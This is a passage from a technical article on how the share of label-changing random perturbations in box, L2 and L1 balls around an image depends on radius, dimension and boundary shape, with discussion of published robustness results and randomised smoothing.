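1. Draw d independent numbers g₁, …, g_d from the density proportional to e^(−|t|ᵖ). For p = 2 this is a normal distribution with variance 1/2, and for p = 1 it is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails.
2. Draw one more number Z from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
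3. Divide every gᵢ by (|g₁|ᵖ + … + |g_d|ᵖ + Z)^(1/p), then multiply by ε.

Without Z, the point would always land on the surface. Adding Z pulls it slightly inwards by a random factor with the same distribution as U^(1/d), the factor in the method Prochno and colleagues describe.

Barthe and colleagues give a shortcut that avoids the exponential draw. For the L2 ball, their method draws d + 2 normal random numbers, scales them to Euclidean length ε and discards the last two. For the L1 ball, it draws d + 1 Laplace random numbers, scales them so that their absolute values add up to ε and discards the last one.

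Rejection sampling works well in two or three dimensions but is useless for images. It samples an L2 ball by drawing points from the box around it and keeping those that fall inside the ball. The fraction kept is the ball's share of the box's volume, which is 79% for a disc. For a ball around a CIFAR-10 image, it would take about 10⁴³⁹⁰ draws to keep one point.

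## How does the fraction change with radius at a flat boundary?

When the decision boundary is flat, F has a closed form, and a perturbation's effect depends only on how far it moves the image towards the boundary. Let w be the unit vector that points from the image straight at the boundary. A perturbation δ moves the image a distance w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d in that direction, and the image crosses the boundary if w·δ exceeds D. F is the probability that this happens for a uniformly random δ.

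### The normal law

In a box, the coordinates of δ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance ε²/3. The variance of w·δ is therefore

(w₁² + … + w_d²) · ε²/3 = ε²/3,

because the squares of w's entries add up to 1. So w·δ has standard deviation σ = ε/√3, the same as a single coordinate, whatever the direction of the boundary and the number of dimensions. If many pixels contribute to w and none dominates, w·δ is a sum of many small independent terms, and the central limit theorem makes its distribution close to normal. This gives

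F(ε) ≈ Φ(−D/σ), with σ = ε/√3,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. The dimension d does not appear. Other norm balls follow the same law with a different σ.

The formula is accurate for a boundary that depends on thousands of coordinates. With D = 0.05 and equal weights on all 3,072 coordinates, it overstates F by about 1.4% at radius 4/255 and by less than 0.1% at 8/255. If only 100 equally weighted coordinates mattered, the true fraction would be about 2% below the formula's value at 8/255 but more than a third below it at 4/255, because the approximation is worst when violations are rare. *Slices, slabs, and sections of the unit hypercube* derives exact formulas for the volume that a flat cut removes from a cube, but in general they sum over the cube's vertices, and a CIFAR-10 box has about 10⁹²⁵ of them.

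For Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normal variable to each pixel, the law is exact in every direction. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use it in reverse, to get the boundary distance from an error rate:

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(F).

In their example, a linear classifier that fails on 1% of noisy images at σ = 0.1 has its nearest failure at distance 0.23 from the original image. With 3,072 coordinates, a typical noisy image lies 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far. In three dimensions it would lie about 0.17 away, closer than the nearest failure.

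### The running example

The table uses the CIFAR-10 image with a flat boundary at D = 0.05, equal weights on all coordinates, and every pixel far enough from 0 and 1 that the box stays within the permitted range. Elasticity is the percentage rise in F per 1% rise in radius, for very small changes.

| Radius ε | D/σ | F(ε) | Elasticity | A 10% larger radius multiplies F by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
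| 2/255 | 11.0 | about 10⁻²⁸ | 123 | over 40,000 |
| 4/255 | 5.5 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 31 | 15 |
| 8/255 | 2.8 | 0.29% | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| 16/255 | 1.4 | 8.4% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 32/255 | 0.7 | 25% | 0.9 | 1.08 |

Doubling the radius from 4/255 to 8/255 multiplies F by about 170,000. The next doubling multiplies it by 29, and the one after that by 2.9. F then levels off towards 50%, which it cannot exceed because the input is on the safe side of the boundary.

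The worst-case radius of 0.0009 found earlier is about 0.23/255. F is positive at every radius above this, but the expected number of failures in a million random samples reaches one only at about 4.6/255, 20 times the worst-case radius. Between these two radii, an attacker can change the label, but random testing will almost certainly miss the failure.

### How sensitive the fraction is

Write z for D/σ. Differentiating Φ(−D/σ) gives the elasticity:

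ε F′(ε) / F(ε) = z φ(z) / Φ(−z),

where φ is the density of the normal distribution. For small fractions this is close to z² + 1. Since F determines z, it also determines the elasticity. Anyone who knows F, and knows that the boundary is flat and spread over many pixels, can tell how strongly F depends on the radius without knowing D, ε or d.

At F = 10⁻⁶, for example, z is 4.75 and the elasticity is about 24. A radius 10% larger reduces z to 4.32, and Φ(−4.32) is about 7.8 × 10⁻⁶, so F grows nearly eightfold. The increase is the same for an image with 3,072 coordinates as for one with 150,528. Two papers that report fractions near one in a million could differ by a factor of eight just because their radii differ by 10%.

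An elasticity of 24 is high, but far below the ball volume's elasticity of 3,072, because the violating volume and the ball grow at almost the same rate. By the earlier derivative formula for F, the shell fraction s exceeds F by a proportion equal to the elasticity divided by d. At 8/255 this proportion is 8.5/3,072, so the violating share on the surface of the box is only 0.3% higher, in relative terms, than the share in the whole box.

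### A fixed L2 radius in more dimensions

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a bound for the L2 ball that does contain the dimension. If the boundary is flat and ε is at least D, then

F(ε) ≤ ½ (1 − D²/ε²)^(d/2).

The proof fits the violating part of the ball, which is the cap beyond the plane, inside half of a smaller ball. The smaller ball has radius √(ε² − D²) and is centred on the point of the plane nearest the input. If a point of the cap is at distance r from the input and height h above it, measured towards the boundary, its squared distance from the new centre is r² − 2Dh + D². Since r is at most ε and h is at least D, this is at most ε² − D². The cap therefore lies within the half of the smaller ball beyond the plane. By the power law for volumes, dividing the volume of that half-ball by the volume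 of the original ball gives the bound.

With D = 0.05 and d = 3,072, the bound is about 10⁻⁷ at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 1.1% at a radius of 1. The actual fractions are about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.28%, so the bound is several times too high at both radii but shows a similarly steep increase.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that the chance of finding a failure at random falls exponentially with the dimension, which is true if D and the L2 radius both stay fixed. The per-coordinate spread in an L2 ball is ε/√(d + 2), so as d grows, a random perturbation tends to move less in any one direction, including toward the boundary. At L2 radius 1 and D = 0.05, F is 8.1% with MNIST's 784 coordinates, 0.28% with CIFAR-10's 3,072 and about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁴ with 150,528.

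For a box of fixed radius, by contrast, F does not change with dimension. At 8/255 and D = 0.05, it is 0.29% in all three dimensions, because σ = ε/√3 does not depend on d. Sutton and colleagues explain that the L2 length of perturbations of a fixed L-infinity size grows as √d, which affects how the probability falls. The claim "exponentially rare in high dimensions" therefore applies to L2 balls of fixed radius and does not carry over to the boxes used in most work on images.

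### Boundaries that are not quite flat

Sutton and colleagues extend their result to boundaries of bounded steepness. They describe the boundary as a surface whose height above a flat plane changes by at most L for each unit of sideways movement. Their theorem covers a randomly drawn input as well as a random perturbation, so it includes terms for the chance that the input starts too close to the boundary. The step that matters here concerns a single input with the boundary at height t directly above it. Within a ball of radius ε, a perturbation can move at most ε sideways, so the boundary can come down by at most Lε. Every violation therefore lies above height t − Lε, and the cap bound becomes

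½ (1 − (t/ε − L)²)^(d/2).

This works only if the steepness L is less than t/ε, which is a strict condition. With the boundary 0.05 above the input and an L2 radius of 0.5, L must be below 0.1, a slope of less than 6 degrees. Even at a steepness of 0.05, the bound rises to 1.1%, from about 10⁻⁷ for a flat boundary.

The strictness reflects a real sensitivity to the boundary's shape, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose that the boundary is a shallow cone with its tip 0.05 above the input and sides that slope down at 0.2, or about 11 degrees. Its nearest point is 0.049 from the input, almost the same as for the plane. But a typical perturbation from the ball of radius 0.5 moves the image nearly 0.5 sideways, where the boundary has dropped by 0.1 to a level below the input, so almost every perturbation is a violation. If the sides slope upwards by the same amount, F is about 10⁻⁶¹. For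 the plane, with practically the same D, F is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. A consistent tilt in thousands of directions at once can therefore change F enormously while barely changing D.

Whether the flat law is useful therefore depends on whether real boundaries bend like this. Some early evidence comes from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, which compares the distance to the nearest failure with the radius of the L2 sphere on which 1% of points change label. For linear classifiers, it proves that the ratio of this radius to the distance grows as √d. The flat law also gives the constant, so the ratio should be √d/2.33, or 12.0 for MNIST. In the paper's experiment on telling fours from fives, a linear classifier had an average distance of 0.08 and an average radius of 0.97, a ratio of about 12. Classifiers with quadratic and cubic boundaries had ratios of 11.3 and 10.5, so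 their curvature made little difference. The paper did not compute the 1% radius for a fourth type of classifier, which used a radial kernel. Such classifiers often give one class only small pockets of the space, so noise around an image of the other class may not reach 1% failures at any radius.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that the √d factor survives for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. It also shows that the factor falls to √(d/m) for an attacker who can search only a random subspace of m dimensions, so even a small subspace removes much of the protection that randomness provides. In the running example, searching 31 random directions, about 1% of the total, would reduce the typical distance to a failure to about 0.5, compared with 0.05 for an unrestricted attacker.

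Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary law on neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest failure. Most images fell close to the line the law predicts. An adversarially trained network departed from the line most, and its nearest failures were further away than predicted.

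The law's prediction can still be far off for a single image. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as a miniature poodle, from which the law predicts a failure at distance 0.246. A targeted attack found a poodle at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found another wrong label, "indri", at only 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would fall on the wrong side. Either noise produces indris hundreds of times as often as poodles, or the nearer boundary curves away from the image and has little volume behind it.

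### When the boundary gets closer as the dimension grows

The exponential fall also depends on D staying fixed, and Sutton and colleagues construct a case where it doesn't. Their data fill a ball of radius 1, cut in half by a plane, with one class in each half and no gap between them. The plane is the decision boundary, and every data point gets the right label.

In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near any plane through its centre, so a typical data point is about 1/√d from the boundary. A random perturbation from an L2 ball of radius ε moves it about ε/√d towards or away from the boundary. Both distances shrink at the same rate, so their ratio, D/σ, settles at a value that does not depend on d, and the chance of a changed label stays above zero however large d becomes. For ε = 1, the theorem gives a lower bound of about 12%. Averaging the flat law over the data gives the exact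 limit, arctan(ε)/π, which is 25% for ε = 1.

Moving the two halves apart by a fixed distance brings back the exponential fall. Sutton and colleagues infer that the gap between data and boundary hides a classifier's weaknesses from random testing. A gap is normally a good thing, but this drawback follows from the law, because without a gap failures are close and common, and a few random samples reveal them.

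### A boundary that depends on one pixel

The law for the box assumed that many pixels contribute to w. At the other extreme, the classifier looks at a single pixel and changes its label when that pixel rises by more than D. Franceschi and colleagues note that for the box this makes the problem one-dimensional. The other 3,071 coordinates can do what they like without affecting the label, and

F(ε) = ½ (1 − D/ε) for ε above D, and 0 otherwise.

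The two-pixel image with a vertical boundary was an example of this. Its box fractions would still be 25% and 37.5% however many pixels were added.

| Radius ε | Normal spread equally over 3,072 coordinates | Boundary depends on one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case radius | 0.23/255 | 12.75/255 |
| F at 8/255 | 0.29% | 0 |
| F at 16/255 | 8.4% | 10.2% |
| F at 32/255 | 25% | 30.1% |
| Radius at which F reaches 1% | 9.5/255 | 13.0/255 |

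When the boundary depends on only one pixel, F is zero up to a radius of 12.75/255, then rises to 4.5% at a radius 10% larger and 25% at double the radius. There is almost no range of radii in which failures exist but are too rare to sample. The radius at which 1% of the box fails is only 2% larger than the worst-case radius, whereas for the spread-out boundary it is 41 times as large. The L2 ball has no such exception because it is the same in every direction.

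Both columns of the table have the same d, D and box, so the dimension alone does not determine how sensitive F is to the radius. For a flat boundary, the sensitivity depends on the boundary's distance relative to σ and on whether its normal involves many pixels or a few. Dimension matters when it changes one of these, as it does for an L2 ball of fixed radius or for data that crowd towards the boundary.

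### What is proved for deep ReLU networks

A ReLU network is built from units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. Such a network cuts the input space into regions with flat faces and is linear within each one, so results about flat boundaries can be applied face by face. Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, does this for fully connected networks with a single yes-or-no output and noise drawn uniformly from the surface of an L2 ball of radius ε. The probability that the label stays the same is at least

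1 − N exp(−a²d / (2ε²)),

where N is the total number of units and a is the distance from the input to the nearest face of any region.

The region around an input has at most N faces, and the noisy input can leave it only by crossing the plane of one of them. A cap bound like the one above shows that the probability of crossing any given plane is at most exp(−a²d/(2ε²)). Adding these bounds over at most N planes gives the result, which does not depend on how the units are arranged in layers. Kůrková concludes that if N grows only polynomially with d, the chance of misclassification falls exponentially. The argument does not cover convolutional networks, a standard design for images.

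The distance a to the nearest face can be far smaller than the boundary distance D, because most faces separate two regions with the same label. Measurements suggest that it is. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and found that the average distance to the nearest face stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons, throughout training. For three hidden layers of 64 units, that average is at most 0.008. If pixels run from 0 to 1, Kůrková's bound then gives no guarantee once the L2 radius exceeds about 0.07, an average change of less than one step per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale.

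The same measurements cast doubt on the exponential fall. If a is proportional to 1/N, the exponent is proportional to d/N², which grows with the dimension only if N grows more slowly than √d. For MNIST, √d is 28, which is less than the number of units in one hidden layer of that network. The theorem is correct for a fixed a, but the relevant distance may shrink as the problem grows, as in the example of the two half-balls. A bound based on D would avoid this problem, but it would have to rule out the kind of consistent tilt that makes a shallow cone so different from a plane.

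## Can fractions from different norm balls be compared?

For the CIFAR-10 image with a flat boundary at D = 0.05, the violation fraction is 0.29% in a box of radius 8/255 and about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ in an L2 ball of radius 0.5. Both radii are standard for CIFAR-10, yet the fraction is about 200,000 times as large in the box. A fair comparison requires a rule for when a box and an L2 ball count as the same size, and several conflicting rules exist.

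### Five matching rules

The table matches other balls to a box of radius ε = 8/255 with d = 3,072. Its fractions are for the running example with equal weights on all coordinates. The box's fraction in that example is 0.29%.

| Rule | L2 radius | F in the L2 ball | L1 radius | F in the L1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ball inside the box | 0.031 | 0 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Usual benchmark radius | 0.5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | – | – |
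| Equal volume | 0.84 | 0.05% | 35.5 | 0.11% |
| Equal per-coordinate spread σ | 1.004 | 0.29% | 39.4 | 0.29% |
| Smallest ball containing the box | 1.74 | 5.5% | 96.4 | 13% |

The L1 radii look huge, but an L1 size of 39.4 is an average change of only 0.013 per coordinate.

The first and last rules are useful for proofs but not for comparing fractions. If a verifier proves that the L2 ball of radius 1.74 contains no violations, then the box inside it contains none either. But the box fills only about 10⁻⁹⁶⁶ of the ball's volume, so the violation fraction in one puts almost no limit on the fraction in the other.

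*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses radii of 8/255 for the box and 0.5 for the L2 ball on CIFAR-10. These thresholds come from the literature, where researchers chose them so that an image's true label should stay the same throughout the ball. That condition is sensible for each ball separately, but it doesn't make the balls geometrically equal. The L2 ball has about 10⁻⁶⁹⁷ of the box's volume and half its per-coordinate spread.

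### Matching the spread

For the box, σ is ε/√3. The power law for volumes gives σ for the other two balls.

In an L2 ball of radius ε, the share of the volume within distance t of the centre is (t/ε)ᵈ. The mean squared distance from the centre is therefore

∫₀^ε t² · d·tᵈ⁻¹/εᵈ dt = ε² d/(d + 2).

By symmetry, each of the d coordinates contributes equally to this, so σ = ε/√(d + 2).

For the L1 ball, consider the points whose first coordinate exceeds t. Sliding them back by t along that coordinate turns them into exactly half of an L1 ball of radius ε − t. Counting both signs, the chance that the first coordinate changes by more than t is therefore (1 − t/ε)ᵈ, and

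σ² = ∫₀^ε 2t(1 − t/ε)ᵈ dt = 2ε²/((d + 1)(d + 2)).

In high dimensions this makes σ about √2 ε/d.

Flipping the sign of any coordinate leaves all three balls unchanged, so the coordinates of δ are uncorrelated. The movement towards a flat boundary, w·δ, therefore has standard deviation σ in each ball. If the boundary depends about equally on many coordinates, balls with the same σ have the same violation fraction under the normal approximation. To have the same σ as a box of radius ε, an L2 ball needs radius ε√((d + 2)/3) and an L1 ball needs radius ε√((d + 1)(d + 2)/6). Matching σ also matches the typical Euclidean distance from the image, because the mean squared distance is dσ² in each ball.

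The same reasoning converts a fraction F₁ measured in one ball into the fraction F₂ expected in another:

F₂ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(F₁) · σ₁/σ₂).

In the box, for example, the fraction is 0.29%. The L2 ball of radius 0.5 has a σ about half as large, which raises D/σ from 2.76 to 5.54 and gives a fraction of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, close to the exact value. The size difference therefore explains the whole gap between the two fractions.

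### Matching the volume

Since violation fractions are measured by volume, it may seem natural to compare norm balls of equal volume. An appendix to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* argues for this in response to a comparison Goodfellow made on MNIST in 2015. Goodfellow observed that an L2 ball of radius 3.96 can contain both a natural 3 and a natural 7, whereas an L-infinity ball (a box) of radius 3.96/√784, or 0.14, blocked such changes of class, and concluded that the L-infinity norm was the better choice. The appendix objects that this L2 ball contains the whole box and is vastly larger, so it is almost bound to include more problem images. At equal volume, the L2 radius is only about 0.48√d times the box's, where d is the number of pixels, so the ball of radius 3.96 should be compared with a box of radius about 0.3.

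According to the appendix, the box should still be the better choice for MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Its counterexample uses drawings of sports balls in which no pixel differs by more than 0.11 between any two images. A box of radius 0.11 around the basketball therefore includes the football, but the L2 ball of equal volume does not. The appendix concludes that the right norm depends on the application.

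Even researchers who try to match volumes can end up with very different ones. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) converts a box radius into an L2 radius by multiplying by √(d/π), which it describes as an overestimate within a constant factor. For an MNIST box of radius 0.1, this gives 1.58, whereas the exact value is 1.36. The radius is only 16% too large, but the ball has over 10⁵⁰ times the box's volume. For CIFAR-10, the paper converts 2/255 into 36/255, which fits the formula only if d = 1,024, the number of pixels. Counting three colour values per pixel gives d = 3,072, for which the formula gives 63/255 and exact matching gives 54/255. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) later used the same formula to choose an L2 ball of "roughly the same" volume.

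Matching the volumes exactly doesn't equalise the fractions either. In the running example, the L2 ball with the same volume as the box has a fraction of 0.05%, about a sixth of the box's.

### Equal volumes with almost no overlap

A box and an L2 ball with the same centre and volume overlap heavily in two dimensions but share almost none of their volume at d = 3,072. A typical point of the box lies about 32ε from the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.26ε, while the ball's radius is 26.9ε, 20 standard deviations less. A typical point of the ball exceeds the box's limit in about 4% of its coordinates, or 120.

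The overlap can be bounded by a standard argument. For any θ > 0, the share of the box inside a ball of radius r is at most

e^(θr²/ε²) · (∫₀¹ e^(−θu²) du)ᵈ.

With r = 26.9ε, the best choice of θ is about 1.28, which gives a bound of about 0.942 per coordinate. Raised to the power 3,072, this is below 10⁻⁷⁹, so less than that fraction of the box lies inside the ball. Since the volumes are equal, the fraction of the ball inside the box is the same.

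Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, prove that this overlap goes to zero as the dimension grows. Their bound is looser, at about 10⁻¹³ for CIFAR-10, but leads to the same conclusion. They use this result to explain why training a network to resist attacks in one ball protects it poorly against attacks in the other.

Their experiments only partly support this. They used equal-volume radii of about 0.03 for the box and 0.8 for the L2 ball, and PGD attacks in the two balls did land in different places. On an undefended network, the largest change to any coordinate averaged 0.075 for attacks in the L2 ball, more than twice the box's limit. Attacks in the box had an average L2 length of 1.4, compared with the L2 ball's radius of 0.8. But a network trained on box attacks still classified 37% of L2-attacked images correctly,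 compared with 52% for a network trained on L2 attacks and 0% for an undefended one. If protection depended on the volume the two balls share, training on box attacks should have given almost no protection against L2 attacks.

Conversely, *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) compares an L1 ball with a box that contains most of the ball's volume. None of the L1 attacks it found lay in the box, and none of the box attacks lay in the L1 ball, so shared volume is a poor guide to whether two balls contain the same attacks.

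Equal volume is also a poor guide to whether two balls have the same violation fraction. *The maximum entropy principle and volumetric properties of Orlicz balls* (2020) describes a threshold that Schechtman and Schmuckenschläger discovered. Suppose two balls from different norms have equal volume, and the second is then enlarged by a factor t. As the dimension grows, the share of the first ball inside the second tends to 0 if t is below a critical value, 1/2 if t equals it, and 1 if t is above it. *A note on critical intersections of classical and Schatten p-balls* (2023) notes that Schmuckenschläger settled the critical case for the box as well.

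For a box inside an enlarged L2 ball, the critical factor is √(πe/6), or about 1.19. Enlarging the equal-volume ball by this factor gives its points the same typical distance from the centre as the box's points, which is the equal-σ rule. At d = 3,072, about half of the box lies inside the L2 ball of radius 1.004, but the ball has 10²³⁴ times the box's volume, so almost none of the ball lies inside the box. Samples from the box and the ball would still both give a fraction of 0.29%, because the two kinds of noise move the image towards a flat boundary by the same amounts.

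### A theorem for every Lp ball

Franceschi and colleagues prove a version of the equal-σ rule that covers every Lp norm with p at least 1. They consider the radius r_α at which uniform noise in the ball changes the label with a chosen probability α, and compare it with the worst-case radius r*. For a linear classifier with weights w and any small enough α,

ζ₁(α) · K ≤ r_α/r* ≤ ζ₂(α) · K, where K = d^(1/p) ‖w‖_q/‖w‖₂.

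Here q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on α but not on the image, the weights or the dimension. For the L2 ball, K is always √d. For the box, K is the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean length. This ratio is √d if all the weights are equal and 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero weight.

The dependence on w comes entirely from the worst-case radius. If w has Euclidean length 1, then r* is D/‖w‖_q. Multiplying the inequality by r* cancels the norm of w and leaves r_α between ζ₁D·d^(1/p) and ζ₂D·d^(1/p). Since σ is roughly proportional to ε/d^(1/p), by the theorem the violation fraction reaches α when σ reaches some multiple of D. That multiple can vary within limits because the theorem covers every direction of the boundary, including those where w·δ is far from normal.

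For a boundary facing in a random direction, Franceschi and colleagues show that K is close to a constant times √d for every p above 1. With 3,072 coordinates, K is about 44 for the box and 55 for the L2 ball. For the L1 ball, K grows slightly faster, as √(2d ln d), and is roughly 200. Noise therefore has to be much larger than the worst-case radius to cause many failures for all three shapes.

### How flat the boundary has to be

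To extend the theorem to neural networks, Franceschi and colleagues define a "locally approximately flat" boundary. The definition uses the plane tangent to the boundary at the point nearest the input, and two planes parallel to it, one closer to the input by a proportion γ of the distance between the input and that point, and one further away by the same proportion. Within a ball of radius η around the input, every point before the nearer plane must keep the input's label, and every point beyond the further plane must have a different one. The boundary can take any shape between the two planes. The theorem then holds with its lower limit multiplied by 1 − γ and its upper limit by 1 + γ, provided that η is at least as large as the noise radius.

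This is a strict condition for images. In the running example with γ = 0.1, the boundary has to stay between 0.045 and 0.055 from the image, measured straight towards the boundary, throughout a box whose typical points are 1.00 from the image. Even then, F could be anywhere from 0.12% to 0.65%. Franceschi and colleagues note that the condition only needs to hold with high probability over the noise, which makes it more realistic. As evidence, they show that the boundaries of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, are almost straight in two-dimensional slices taken along random directions near several photographs. But a slice along one random direction might not reveal a slight tilt shared by thousands of directions, like the shallow cone's.

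### Testing the shapes on classifiers

Franceschi and colleagues then measured how the smallest radius at which 1.5% of noisy copies change label varies with p. The first classifier was linear and separated the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. They searched for this radius for each of 1,000 test images at each p. They predicted it by multiplying the worst-case radius by the value of K for a random direction and by a single fitted constant, about 0.72 including a factor of √2. They report that the predictions closely matched the measurements at every p.

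The second was VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images. They kept the constant from MNIST and estimated the worst-case radius with an attack, since a deep network has no formula for it. The prediction was again close at every p. This is good evidence for the √d scaling, because a constant fitted to a linear classifier on small grey digits also worked for a deep network on large colour photographs.

It is weaker evidence about the fractions themselves. For a boundary in a random direction, the normal law gives a constant of 0.65 for the L2 ball and 1.13 for the box, so a single value of 0.72 can't be exact for both. Predicting the box radius with 0.72 instead of 1.13 would make it about 36% too small. At that radius the true fraction would be 0.03% instead of 1.5%, even though the error in the radius might look minor on a plot where radii vary widely with p.

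Franceschi and colleagues also tested rounding error, which behaves roughly like box noise. For 8,000 ImageNet images, they predicted how coarsely each could be rounded before VGG-19 changed its label, and the predictions were a good approximation. Most images kept their label with only 3 bits, or eight levels, per value.

### When the boundary favours a few pixels

The equal-σ rule fails when w·δ isn't close to normal. If the label depends on a single pixel, w·δ is that pixel's change, and its distribution has a different shape in each ball. The change is uniform between −ε and ε in the box, nearly normal in the L2 ball, and longer-tailed in the L1 ball.

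| Ball | σ | Boundary spread over all coordinates | Boundary depends on one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, radius 8/255 | 0.018 | 0.29% | 0 |
| L2, radius 1.004 | 0.018 | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| L1, radius 39.4 | 0.018 | 0.29% | 1.0% |
| Box, radius 16/255 | 0.036 | 8.4% | 10.2% |
| L2, radius 2.01 | 0.036 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| L1, radius 78.7 | 0.036 | 8.4% | 7.1% |

At the smaller σ, the L1 ball has the highest fraction for the one-pixel boundary and the box's fraction is zero. At the larger σ, the order is reversed. So no fixed correction to the radius could make the fractions from the three shapes agree for both kinds of boundary. The fractions disagree most when failures are rare.

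Real classifiers presumably fall between these extremes. A test by Franceschi and colleagues shows that the direction of the boundary can matter. They added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet images and kept the total noise fixed. If the boundary's direction were unrelated to the pixels, the noise size at which 15% of copies change label should be between ½√d and 2√d times the boundary distance. Most images roughly fell within this range, but some with many white pixels needed more noise than the upper limit. They suggest that this is because white pixels are often background, so their positions are related to the direction of the boundary. The equal-σ rule is less reliable for noise that favours particular pixels, even if the boundary is flat.

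### From a noise fraction to a guarantee for the box

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, provides another link between shapes. It turns a violation fraction under noise into a guarantee against every perturbation up to some size. For Gaussian noise, a theorem by Cohen and colleagues guarantees that the smoothed classifier keeps its label within L2 distance

−σ Φ⁻¹(F),

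where F is the share of noisy copies on which the original classifier changes its label. This is the same distance as under the flat-boundary law, because a flat boundary is the worst case for a given F.

The guarantee covers a box only if the L2 ball contains it, so the largest box covered has a radius √d times smaller than the ball's. Covering a box of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. If F is 1%, the noise then needs a standard deviation of 0.75 per pixel value, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the standard deviation must be 5.2. A classifier could hardly recognise anything under that much noise, let alone classify 99% of the noisy copies correctly.

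*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that no noise distribution can avoid the factor of √d if the guarantee has to hold for every possible classifier. For such a guarantee, shifting the noise by any perturbation in the box must barely change its distribution, or some classifier could distinguish the shifted noise from the original. The longest perturbations in the box have L2 length ε√d, so the noise must spread widely in their directions. At least d/2 of these directions are at right angles to one another, so the spread adds up, and the variance of nearly every pixel's noise has to grow in proportion to d. The paper concludes that certifying an L2 ball and dividing its radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do for the box.

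Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, call this indirect evidence, because a need for large noise doesn't prove that the smoothed classifier will be inaccurate. Their theorem limits accuracy directly. It shows that a method that uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise can't certify useful accuracy for boxes with a radius much above the order of 1/√d, even if the noise distribution varies from image to image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that Gaussian noise has essentially the best possible dependence on d, and that uniform noise in an L1 ball or a box does worse. A uniform violation fraction is therefore a particularly poor starting point for such a guarantee.

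Later methods try to overcome the limit. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) applies the noise in a lower-dimensional space and uses this to derive an L2 guarantee for the full image. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) measures the label probabilities under a second noise distribution as well as the original one. Under assumptions about how the probability is concentrated, it proves an L2 guarantee whose radius grows as √d, which is enough to cover a box of fixed radius in any dimension.

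## How do pixel limits and image resolution change the fraction?

Two studies can use the same norm and radius and still sample different images. Pixel values are limited to the range 0 to 1, the same picture can exist at several resolutions, many networks rescale the colour channels, and stored images allow only whole steps of 1/255. Each of these factors can change F by orders of magnitude.

### Pixels that can only get brighter

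A black pixel has the value 0, so a perturbation can only brighten it. In a box of radius ε, its value can range from 0 to ε instead of from −ε to ε, which halves the permitted volume. Suppose an MNIST digit has 600 black pixels and 184 grey pixels that can change by up to ε in either direction. The permitted region is then 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸¹, of the full box. If only permitted images counted as violations but F were still measured as a fraction of the full box, F could not exceed 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, even for a network that failed on every permitted image.

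One way to handle this is to ignore the limits and feed the network pixel values below 0. Another is to sample uniformly from the permitted region, drawing each black pixel's new value from between 0 and ε. A third is to sample from the full box and then clip the result by setting every negative value to 0.

Both sampling from the permitted region and clipping brighten a black background. A black pixel rises by ε/2 on average when sampled from the permitted region, and by ε/4 with clipping, because clipping sets half the draws to 0. At ε = 8/255, these increases are 4 and 2 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The average over 600 such pixels varies by only about 0.01ε from one sample to the next, so the background brightens by nearly the same small amount in practically every sample, in addition to the noise.

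The two methods also test the network on different images. A clipped sample almost always has about 300 of the 600 black pixels at exactly 0, which puts it on the boundary of the permitted region, and the boundary has no volume. The chance that all 600 stay above 0 is about 10⁻¹⁸¹. A fraction measured with clipping is therefore a probability but not a share of any volume.

The haze matters when it moves the image towards or away from the decision boundary. The table applies the flat law to this digit, with D = 0.05, ε = 8/255 and weights of equal size on all 784 pixels. Brightening a pixel with a positive weight moves the image towards the boundary.

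| Black pixels with a positive weight | F, full box | F, permitted region | F, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 of 600 | 0.29% | 51% | 2.3% |
| 300 of 600 | 0.29% | 0.001% | 0.003% |
| 255 of 600 | 0.29% | about 10⁻¹⁷ | about 10⁻⁹ |

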